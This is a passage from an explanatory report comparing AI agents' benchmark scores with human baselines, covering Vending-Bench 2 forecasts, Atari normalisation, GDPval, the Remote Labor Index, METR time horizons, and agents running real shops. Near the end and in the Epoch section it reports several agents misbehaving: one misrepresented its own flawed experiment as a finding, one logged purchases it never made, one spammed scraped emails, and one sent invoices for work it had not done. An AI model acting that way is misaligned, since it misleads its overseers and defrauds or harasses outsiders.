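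The way researchers average a model's runs also affects the gap. Andon Labs ranks models by the ordinary mean but lets readers switch to the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. Two runs of $4,000 and $16,000 have an ordinary mean of $10,000 and a geometric mean of $8,000. The geometric mean penalises erratic models, and a single run that ends with nothing reduces it to zero. It would be a sensible choice for an owner with only one machine, who can't offset a disastrous year with profits from other machines.

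### Where to put zero

The $500 floor makes little difference to the comparison with $63,000, but it made a large difference in the first version of Vending-Bench. The one person who played finished with $844, and xAI's Grok 4 later averaged $4,694, which is 5.6 times as much. Both started with $500, though, so the person gained $344 and Grok gained an average of $4,194, which is 12 times as much.

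A third floor is the $366 the person would have had left after doing nothing for the same 67 days except paying the daily fee. Measured from there, the same two results give a third ratio, with Grok doing about nine times as well as the person.

People easily mix up these measures. IntuitionLabs compares models' average profit with "a human baseline of only $844", but that figure is a total that includes the $500 the human started with. The human's profit was $344, so the comparison makes the models' lead look smaller than it was.

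The choice of zero point matters when the human baseline is close to it. If a person finished with $510, a profit of $10, a model that finished with $600 would have made ten times the profit but ended with only 18% more money. A large ratio of profits may mean only that the person barely broke even.

For Vending-Bench 2, the do-nothing score of $0 is the most natural floor, because the score then measures everything the player added by working. The starting $500 is a better floor for someone deciding whether to invest, since an investor who gets back $500 has gained nothing.

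A simple program's score can also serve as the floor, which makes the scale stricter. In MerchantBench, the online shop simulation, the best model made 27% of the human average. If the rule-based program's 24,480 yuan counts as zero, that share falls to 18%. The lower figure better reflects what the language model contributed, since a short program can make the first 24,480 yuan without one.

### What "above human" meant on Atari

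Research on video games made the normalised score popular, and its history shows how much the score depends on the person who sets the top of the scale. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DQN on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. Each game awards points on its own scale, so the researchers set random play at 0% and the average score of a professional games tester at 100%. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes each. DQN scored more than 75% on 29 of the 49 games.

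In Video Pinball, random play scored 16,257 points, the tester 17,298 and DQN 42,684. DQN's score was 2.5 times the tester's, but its normalised score was 2,539%, because the tester had beaten random play by only 6%. The first version of Vending-Bench shows a weaker form of the same effect.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, set 100% at the human world record instead of the tester's score. In Video Pinball, where the record is about 89 million points, this lowers DQN's normalised score from 2,539% to 0.03%. The drop is smaller in Breakout, from 1,327% to 46%, because DQN scored 401 there, against 32 for the tester and a record of 864.

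World records are not an entirely fair comparison either. A record holder can keep one game going for hours, while DQN and the tester had five minutes, so part of the enormous gap in Video Pinball comes from playing time. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore also proposed lifting the limit on how long a program may play. Their main objection, that "above human" had meant above one tester with two hours of practice, holds even if the limit stays.

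The $844 baseline had the same weakness, and the $63,000 figure has the opposite problem because it describes someone who gets nearly everything right. A model could do far better than most people and still score 0.26 on that scale.

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* shows how a scale can avoid this problem when a task has a perfect answer. An agent looks at about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and draws the floor plans. Random answers count as 0 and perfect ones as 1. The human baseline and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 0.586. On the Atari scale, Carbon would score 100%, and readers might think that nothing was left to improve. Blueprint-Bench 2's scale shows that the model has matched the human baseline and that both are far from perfect. This approach wouldn't work for Vending-Bench 2, because it has no perfect score to put at 1.

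### Two forecasts for $63,000

We can also state a gap in time. Andon Labs estimates that the best Chinese models on Vending-Bench 2 are about 111 days behind the best Western ones. Both groups keep improving, so we can look up when the best Western models had the score that the best Chinese models have now. The good player's score stays at $63,000 and no model has reached it yet, so stating the gap between the best model and the good player in time requires a forecast.

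The simplest forecast assumes that the record keeps rising by the same number of dollars each month. In September 2026, the straight line that Andon Labs fits through the record scores rose by $822 a month. GPT-6 Astra was $47,485 short of $63,000, and closing that gap at $822 a month would take about 58 months (47,485/822). *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) dates the model's launch to September 3, so the record would reach $63,000 in late June 2031.

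The alternative is to assume that the record keeps doubling at the same rate. It rose from $5,478 to $15,515 in the nine and a half months between the launches of Gemini 3 Pro and Astra. That is 1.5 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. Reaching $63,000 would take two more doublings, so a model would get there in late September 2027.

We can now redo both calculations with Gemini 4 Carbon's score. Google made the model generally available on November 10, nearly two weeks after announcing it (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). The table also shows the forecasts we would have made in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 held the record and the fitted slope was $693 a month. The last row still uses the September slope of $822 a month. We measure all doubling times from Gemini 3 Pro.

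| Latest record | Score | Doubling time | $63,000 on a straight line | $63,000 by constant doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $8,018 | 4.7 months | September 2032 | April 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | $15,515 | 6.3 months | June 2031 | September 2027 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | $16,484 | 7.4 months | July 2031 | January 2028 |

Since February, the straight-line forecast has moved more than a year earlier and the doubling forecast nine months later, because progress has been faster than the early line but slower than the early doubling rate. If that continues, a model will reach $63,000 between 2028 and 2031.

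The last two months are poor evidence of a slowdown, because the record rises in uneven jumps. It rose by $969 between Astra and Carbon, about half of what the line predicts and less than a quarter of what doubling every 6.3 months would give. But Opus 5 also raised the record only slightly, just before Astra raised it by a large amount.

The line fits the record scores well. Andon Labs reports an *R*² of 0.95, meaning the line accounts for 95% of the variation in those scores. But over a period this short, a line also fits exponential growth well. A straight line fitted to a curve that triples smoothly in a year, as the record roughly has, would have an *R*² of 0.98. The two forecasts diverge only later. By May 2027, the line would put the record at about $21,000 and constant doubling would put it at about $29,000. By November 2027, the figures would be about $26,000 and $51,000, far enough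 apart to tell which forecast is closer despite luck in the scores.

The slope also depends on which models go into the fit. A line through Gemini 3 Pro and Astra alone rises $1,057 a month, well above $822, probably because the $822 line also includes older models. A fit through the Grok models alone gives $929 a month, according to Andon Labs. Scores rose from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7, but almost half of that gain came between Grok 4.5, at $3,887, and Grok 4.6, at $9,047, and Grok 4.7 added only $1,490 more.

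For Chinese models the slope is $1,047 a month, with an *R*² of 0.98. Andon Labs extends that line and forecasts that it will cross the Western one in October 2027. The forecast is fragile because the two slopes differ by only $225 a month, and each could easily be wrong by that much. The fitted slope for all record models changed by $129 between early 2026 and September. The most recent Chinese result among the ten best models in September, GLM-5.3's $8,164, was slightly below GLM-5.2's $8,314.

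Random variation between runs matters much less than any of this. If Astra's true average were $1,074 higher or lower (the published margin), the straight-line date and the doubling date would each move by about six weeks.

### What would break the curves

The straight-line forecast would be too slow if a model fixed two weaknesses at once, because the gains multiply. In the invented snack example, halving the cost of goods raises profit by 78%. Switching to products with twice the reference price doubles profit if the number of sales and the relative costs stay the same. A model that did both would multiply its profit before fees by almost 3.6, which would take Carbon from $16,484 to about $59,000. Carbon may already have made some of these gains, and expensive products may sell less often. Still, a single new model could achieve years of forecast progress at once by learning to try unusual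 products and bargain harder for them.

Constant doubling would fail if models ran out of things to improve. Buying goods for less can raise profit only up to a limit. In the same example, even cutting the cost per item from $4 to nothing multiplies profit by 2.8, which would bring Carbon to about $46,000. To reach $63,000, it would also need better products or more sales, and a single machine has limited slots and passers-by.

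Most tests have a maximum score, so any upward trend must eventually flatten. Latent.Space reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around unfamiliar puzzles, which leaves little room for improvement on either. If scores on Vending-Bench 2 levelled off, the cause would instead be either the simulated market or the models themselves, and it would take some work to find out which.

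The record also depends on what developers train for. Anthropic's newest models, for example, have not matched Opus 5. Training models to refuse less often or write better code may not change how well they bargain, and training against dishonesty could reduce what some models earn in this simulation. The record can't fall, but it could stay the same for a year while models improved at almost everything else.

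Luck also pushes the record up. The record is the highest of many averages (Andon Labs listed 63 models in September), and the top model is more likely than the others to have had good runs. This perhaps exaggerates the record by a few hundred dollars. That hardly matters now, but it would matter to anyone who treats the first score above $63,000 as proof.

The most likely cause of failure is that Andon Labs will replace the test. It replaced the first version after nine months and now lists it as deprecated. A forecast for 2031 assumes that the company will still be running the current version, with the same models and equations for suppliers and customers, almost six years after releasing it. A new version would start a new series of scores, and the old series would end. Forecasts for 2027 or early 2028 are more likely to get a clear answer.

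### How the baseline changes the forecast

These dates are all for the good player, and a typical human could earn much less. The table applies the same two curves to $10,000 and $30,000, round figures for what a decent but unexceptional person might make. Both curves start from Gemini 4 Carbon, one with a slope of $822 and the other with a doubling time of 7.4 months.

| If a decent human earns | Carbon's score as a share of it | Date on a straight line | Date by constant doubling |
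|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 165% | Already passed | Already passed |
| $30,000 | 55% | March 2028 | May 2027 |
| $63,000 | 26% | July 2031 | January 2028 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model to average more than $10,000, with $10,937 by June 2026. Its $937 lead over that mark was smaller than the published margin of $1,181, as was Opus 5's lead. Astra clearly passed the mark in September, finishing more than $5,500 above it. By mid-November, even Fable 5.2 in twelfth place was only $372 short, according to 新智元's figures. If $10,000 is the right baseline, models now routinely beat it.

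The typical human score could be that low. The only person whose result was measured played the first version and gained $5.14 a day. At that pace, a full year would bring the balance to about $2,400, less than half of what Gemini 3 Pro made when the new version came out. By that measure, models were ahead from the start, although the rules have changed since the first version and the person would surely have improved with time.

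A baseline of $30,000 is also easy to defend, because it is close to the $35,000 that the good player would make if suppliers gave no discount and everything else went to plan. Models are a little more than halfway to that baseline, and both curves reach it within about sixteen months.

If the true baseline is half of $63,000, the straight-line forecast date is more than three years earlier, while the doubling date is only seven months earlier. The accuracy of the baseline therefore matters mainly if scores grow by a steady dollar amount. If they keep doubling, models would pass every plausible baseline for an ordinary or good player by early 2028.

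The forecast date also depends on the definition of success. If human-level means 75% of the baseline, the mark DQN passed on more than half of its games, the target drops from $63,000 to $47,250. With the same scores and the same straight line, a model would reach the target in December 2029 instead of July 2031.

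## Baselines from professional work and working time

The $63,000 figure is based on a hypothetical good player, but two other kinds of human baseline come mostly from people who did the work. In the first, researchers give an agent an assignment that a professional has already completed and compare the two results. In the second, they time skilled people on many tasks and work out how long a task can be before an agent is more likely to fail than succeed.

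The same model can score very differently against these baselines. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did at least as well as professionals on 71% of the tasks in the GDPval test, but on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Comparing finished work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark contains 1,320 tasks drawn from the work of 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and estate agents, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). A professional produced a finished file for each task. A second expert compares that file with the model's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

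Because ties count in the model's favour, a model as good as the professionals would score a little above 50%. If experts called 10% of the comparisons ties, for example, it would win 45% and score 55%.

Scores have risen quickly. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o scored 13.7% and that GPT-5, released about 15 months later, scored nearly three times as much. Arora reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. That was a year ago, and today's models would presumably score higher.

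A win rate doesn't measure how badly the model loses. Suppose a model does slightly better than the professional on 71 of 100 tasks. Its work on the other 29 could be slightly worse or disastrously wrong, and the win rate would be the same. An employer could use a model with light supervision if its failures were slight, but would have to check all its work if they were disastrous.

GDPval's choice of occupations is also open to dispute. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI's effects will be concentrated in a few of them. The objection is fair if the aim is to track the strongest models, but GDPval's broad mix is better suited to measuring how much ordinary office work agents can do.

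The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 of them from 358 verified freelancers, with a total price of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took more than 6,000 hours of human work and covered 23 fields. According to Scale AI, the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 25 hours and $600, because a few large projects make up much of the total.

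An agent receives the client's brief and input files and has up to 24 hours to deliver. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent managed six projects, or 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 38 projects, or 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, compared with 20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the rise to July 2026 and puts the figure at 16.1%. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the best agents can probably do more now.

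Some of that increase came from better tools and feedback. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had always spent the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above freelancers' average price. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget so that few projects would reach it. But a client would still have to inspect about six deliverables to find an acceptable one.

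Work that falls just short of the evaluators' standard gets no credit. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but it failed because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

### Why 65% is still a failed task

A third comparison comes from Epoch AI, where the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of his job to AI in February 2026. The AI failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes a web interface that Claude Code built for an economic model, which worked but had too many errors and gaps to be usable. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of building it correctly on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

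The Epoch Automation Reports extended this to 11 tasks in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Six models each had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

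Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, with work that met an average of 65% of the items on the rubric, the list of requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. But Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every one of these products or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, in either time or difficulty.

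If a task has ten requirements and an agent has the same independent chance *p* of meeting each, its chance of meeting all ten is *p*^10.

| Share of requirements met | Share of tasks with all ten met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 80% would improve the work a lot but still leave nearly nine tasks in ten unfinished. Most of the finished tasks would come in the last few points before 100%. Real requirements tend to fail together, since an agent that misunderstands an assignment will fail several at once, so complete success is more common than in the table for the same average.

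The calculation also treats all requirements as equally hard, but the ones agents still miss may be the hardest. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A reader who trusted such a report would be misinformed even if everything else in it were correct.

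The value of a partly correct draft depends on how long it takes to check and repair. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to do a task alone. If checking the agent's draft takes one hour and fixing it takes three, the draft saves six hours. If the employee has to redo most of the analysis to find the errors, the draft may save nothing. Ho judged that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 had enough problems that it was better to rewrite it from scratch.

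Pass-or-fail grading hides progress when agents fail nearly every task. In GDPx, a test of 206 specialist tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 follows with 16.4%. The legal and finance tasks normally earn credit only for complete success, so Kan and colleagues use partial credit to see differences between models there. Both methods are useful, but only the stricter one shows an employer how much work an agent could take over.

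Epoch's score leaves out work that agents already do well. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing such tasks, the score could stay well below 100% while agents take over more of the organisation's work.

Newer models have not yet met the standard either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others in November, and none met it.

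### Measuring tasks by the time people need

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. According to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the specialists earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

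METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary mean.

Each agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve for its chance of success, which can be written as

chance of success = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*]

where *t* is the human time for the task and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. In an invented example with *h* = 8 hours and *b* = 1, the agent would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be two hours.

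The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

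The first three readings below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fourth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | January 2026 |
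| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – | November 2026 |

According to Faisal, the horizon of the best models now doubles every 3.6 months. As the horizon has grown, measurements of it have become less certain. In May 2026, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its set had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but according to its title, capabilities still "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

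Few people have done the longest tasks. In January, METR's set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26, so the upper end of the scale relies mostly on estimates. The $63,000 figure is also an estimate, but it covers a whole year of good play, while METR's estimates are for single tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured time horizon. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and switched testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, with no change to the model. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

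### Whose time counts

Averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish in two, four and six hours, and two run out of time after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3.6 hours. If the other two would have needed 12 hours each, the geometric mean for all five would be 5.9 hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. That would raise Opus 4.5's horizon from 5.3 hours to between 6.8 and 7.8 hours. The horizons would move more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

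The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all human times are too short by the same percentage, every model's horizon shifts by the same percentage and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests a possible source of such an error: METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data can't rule out. Their times would be shorter than a typical specialist's, so METR would understate the horizons of the newest models most, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

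A bias in the opposite direction arises because METR's contractors come to each task with little background, whereas an employee knows the code, the customers and what colleagues have already tried. METR therefore says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. If someone who knew the project were four times as fast, a horizon of one 40-hour week would correspond to about ten hours of that person's work.

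Comparing an agent with a contractor is fair because both lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. But a contractor's performance, like a beginner's score on Vending-Bench, is too low a standard for deciding whether an agent can replace that employee, unless the company can write down what the employee knows.

The same proportional increase in human time can add different amounts of difficulty for AI, depending on how long the task is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold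 increases. A model improving at a steady pace would seem to improve quickly in the first range and more slowly after it.

### Why the yardsticks disagree

| Yardstick | Human reference | How the work is judged | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A professional's finished file | Experts compare the files blind | GPT-5.2 wins or ties 70.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | A freelancer's paid work | People decide whether a client would accept it | Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% |
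| Epoch Automation Reports | The standard for employees | A rubric for each task | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra meet 65% of items |
| METR time horizon | Time a skilled contractor needs | Mostly automatic checks | GPT-6 Astra reaches about a work week |

Task length doesn't fully explain the differences. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median project in the Remote Labor Index. If that horizon applied to freelance work, the model should have completed about half of the projects, but it completed only ten of the 240, or 4%.

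The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. Agents still can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. Other work that would take a person hours, including some coding and digital art, takes them minutes. The kind of work and the software it requires probably explain more of the gap between agents' results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index than length does. Many freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound, and agents are still weak at using the professional software for these.

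A task's length matters more when each step depends on earlier ones, as in running a business. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per GDPval task and Fable 5.1 averaged 60. A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes thousands of messages, so doing well on GDPval doesn't show that a model would manage a business well for months.

How much the instructions specify also matters. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already found the client, decided what the client needs and gathered the files, so high scores would not show that an agent could do the whole job. Epoch's tasks leave more for the agent to work out, and the models it tested did worst when they had to infer a style from examples or decide what an experiment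 should test.

METR's newer tests also show weaknesses in models' judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model more easily on work that a computer can check, so progress in coding may not carry over to tasks that require judgement.

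An agent's measured success rate can depend on who or what judges its work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It was far too lenient on two newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people accepted 8.33%. It still ranked models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress but not measure how far agents were from professional work.

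In one bathroom design task, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it supplied was crude and misshapen. A careless judge who didn't open the 3D file would miss this.

Companies' own data could show which measure is closest to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's extrapolated horizons come from scores on a different index rather than from METR's own tests. Even if the ratios are several times too high, the gap between tidy test tasks and ordinary research work is large.

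Money scores avoid one of these problems because an owner can spend every dollar a vending machine makes. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance was 26% of the good player's, and it is worth 26% as much. A chart that meets 65% of the requirements, by contrast, may be useless.

We would have to choose a pass mark to turn Vending-Bench 2 into a task with a time horizon. A simulated year takes a person roughly 27 hours at a beginner's pace, which is less than GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a work week. Astra passes easily if the mark is ending the year with more than the starting $500, but no model has come close to $63,000, even though the task and the human hours are the same for both marks.

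## Agents running real businesses

In Vending-Bench 2, an equation generates the machine's customers each day. A real business has to attract customers, who can haggle, complain or stay away. Since 2025, agents have used real money to run an office shop, a boutique, a café and more than twenty online businesses. Most lost money. Nobody knows whether a person would have lost less, because no one has had people run the same businesses under the same conditions.

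### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first month or so of a shop in the company's San Francisco office run by an agent called Claudius. At the time, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop started with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

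The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius was too generous. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and its worst loss came from buying a large batch and selling them for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

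Vending-Bench doesn't test for this weakness because its customers can't bargain. A model that would grant every request for a discount loses no money there.

Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius and listed these mistakes as ways the agent fell short of a human manager. Most people would surely have taken the $100. It is harder to guess how much profit a person would have made. The shop sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that offered it free. A good manager would have stopped stocking Coke Zero, but would still have had to compete with free drinks.

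By December 2025, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). The business had grown to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, could see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. This made its quotes higher and more realistic.

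A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and miscalculated the remaining amount by $64. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management.

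We can't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and its employees were getting tired of pressing for discounts. Andon Labs also bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Running the old Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools would have helped separate these causes.

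The agents also still relied on people to deliver goods, approve purchases and step in when a deal went wrong. Claudius and Cash were about to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An ordinary owner would have to pay for this supervision, so a comparison with a human shopkeeper should include it in the agent's costs.

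Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, thinks the gap has since closed. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him on the office machine after a year: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Yet his company estimates that a good player would earn several times as much as any model on the simulated machine. Both could be right, because an office has a limited number of staff to sell to, and once the shelves are full and the prices sensible, there may be little more to earn. In the simulation, a player can keep earning more by bargaining harder and selling more valuable products.

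But Petersson gave no measurement, and his company builds these agents. Anthropic could easily check the claim, since its San Francisco office has two machines. An employee could run one for three months while Claudius ran the other, and then they could swap.

An agent's success may also depend on how many customers it has at once. About 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for guests at a conference. Lichtenberg reports that it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but struggled with a hundred at once.

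### A store and a café

Andon Labs' next agents ran businesses with premises, rent and employees. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on April 10, 2026, run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna to make a profit. The store lost $13,000 in its first weeks, according to *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star.

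Luna found contractors and hired staff without much trouble, but it was worse at running the store. It ordered far too many candles, bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and mismanaged the work schedule so badly that the store closed for three days.

Some of the loss came from the founders' decisions. They left out price tags so that customers would have to ask Luna for prices, which probably put some buyers off. They also chose the site, where rent is $250 a day. If one employee works eight hours at $24 an hour, rent and wages come to $442 a day. Luna charges $28 for a mug. If half of that is left after paying for the mug, Luna has to sell about 32 mugs a day to break even, and so would a human manager.

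KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted the store would make a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely. According to Slashdot's summary, a visitor from the news site SFGATE found no customers there five months after the opening, and the store was still losing money fast.

A café managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, opened in Stockholm in mid-April. Human baristas make the coffee, while Mona hires them and orders the supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf for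 customers to see.

In May, the Associated Press (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. The budget was a little over $21,000, and much of it went on one-time setup costs, according to The Durango Herald. A human owner would have had such costs too, so the early figures are little evidence of how well Mona managed the business.

The later figures are more worrying. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings. In the spring, the café had taken at least $120 a day. Fewer than ten sales would have to average more than $12 each to match that, so takings have probably fallen, perhaps because the first visitors came out of curiosity.

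Petersson's explanation is that agents do better in simpler businesses. Another possible reason is that the office shop had customers from the start and, as far as Anthropic's accounts show, paid no rent. The store and the café had to draw people in from the street and sell enough to cover much higher costs.

### Looking for customers online

In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a model took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It made several useful changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue.

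*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned any revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Almost every agent was idle most of the time, including one that was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

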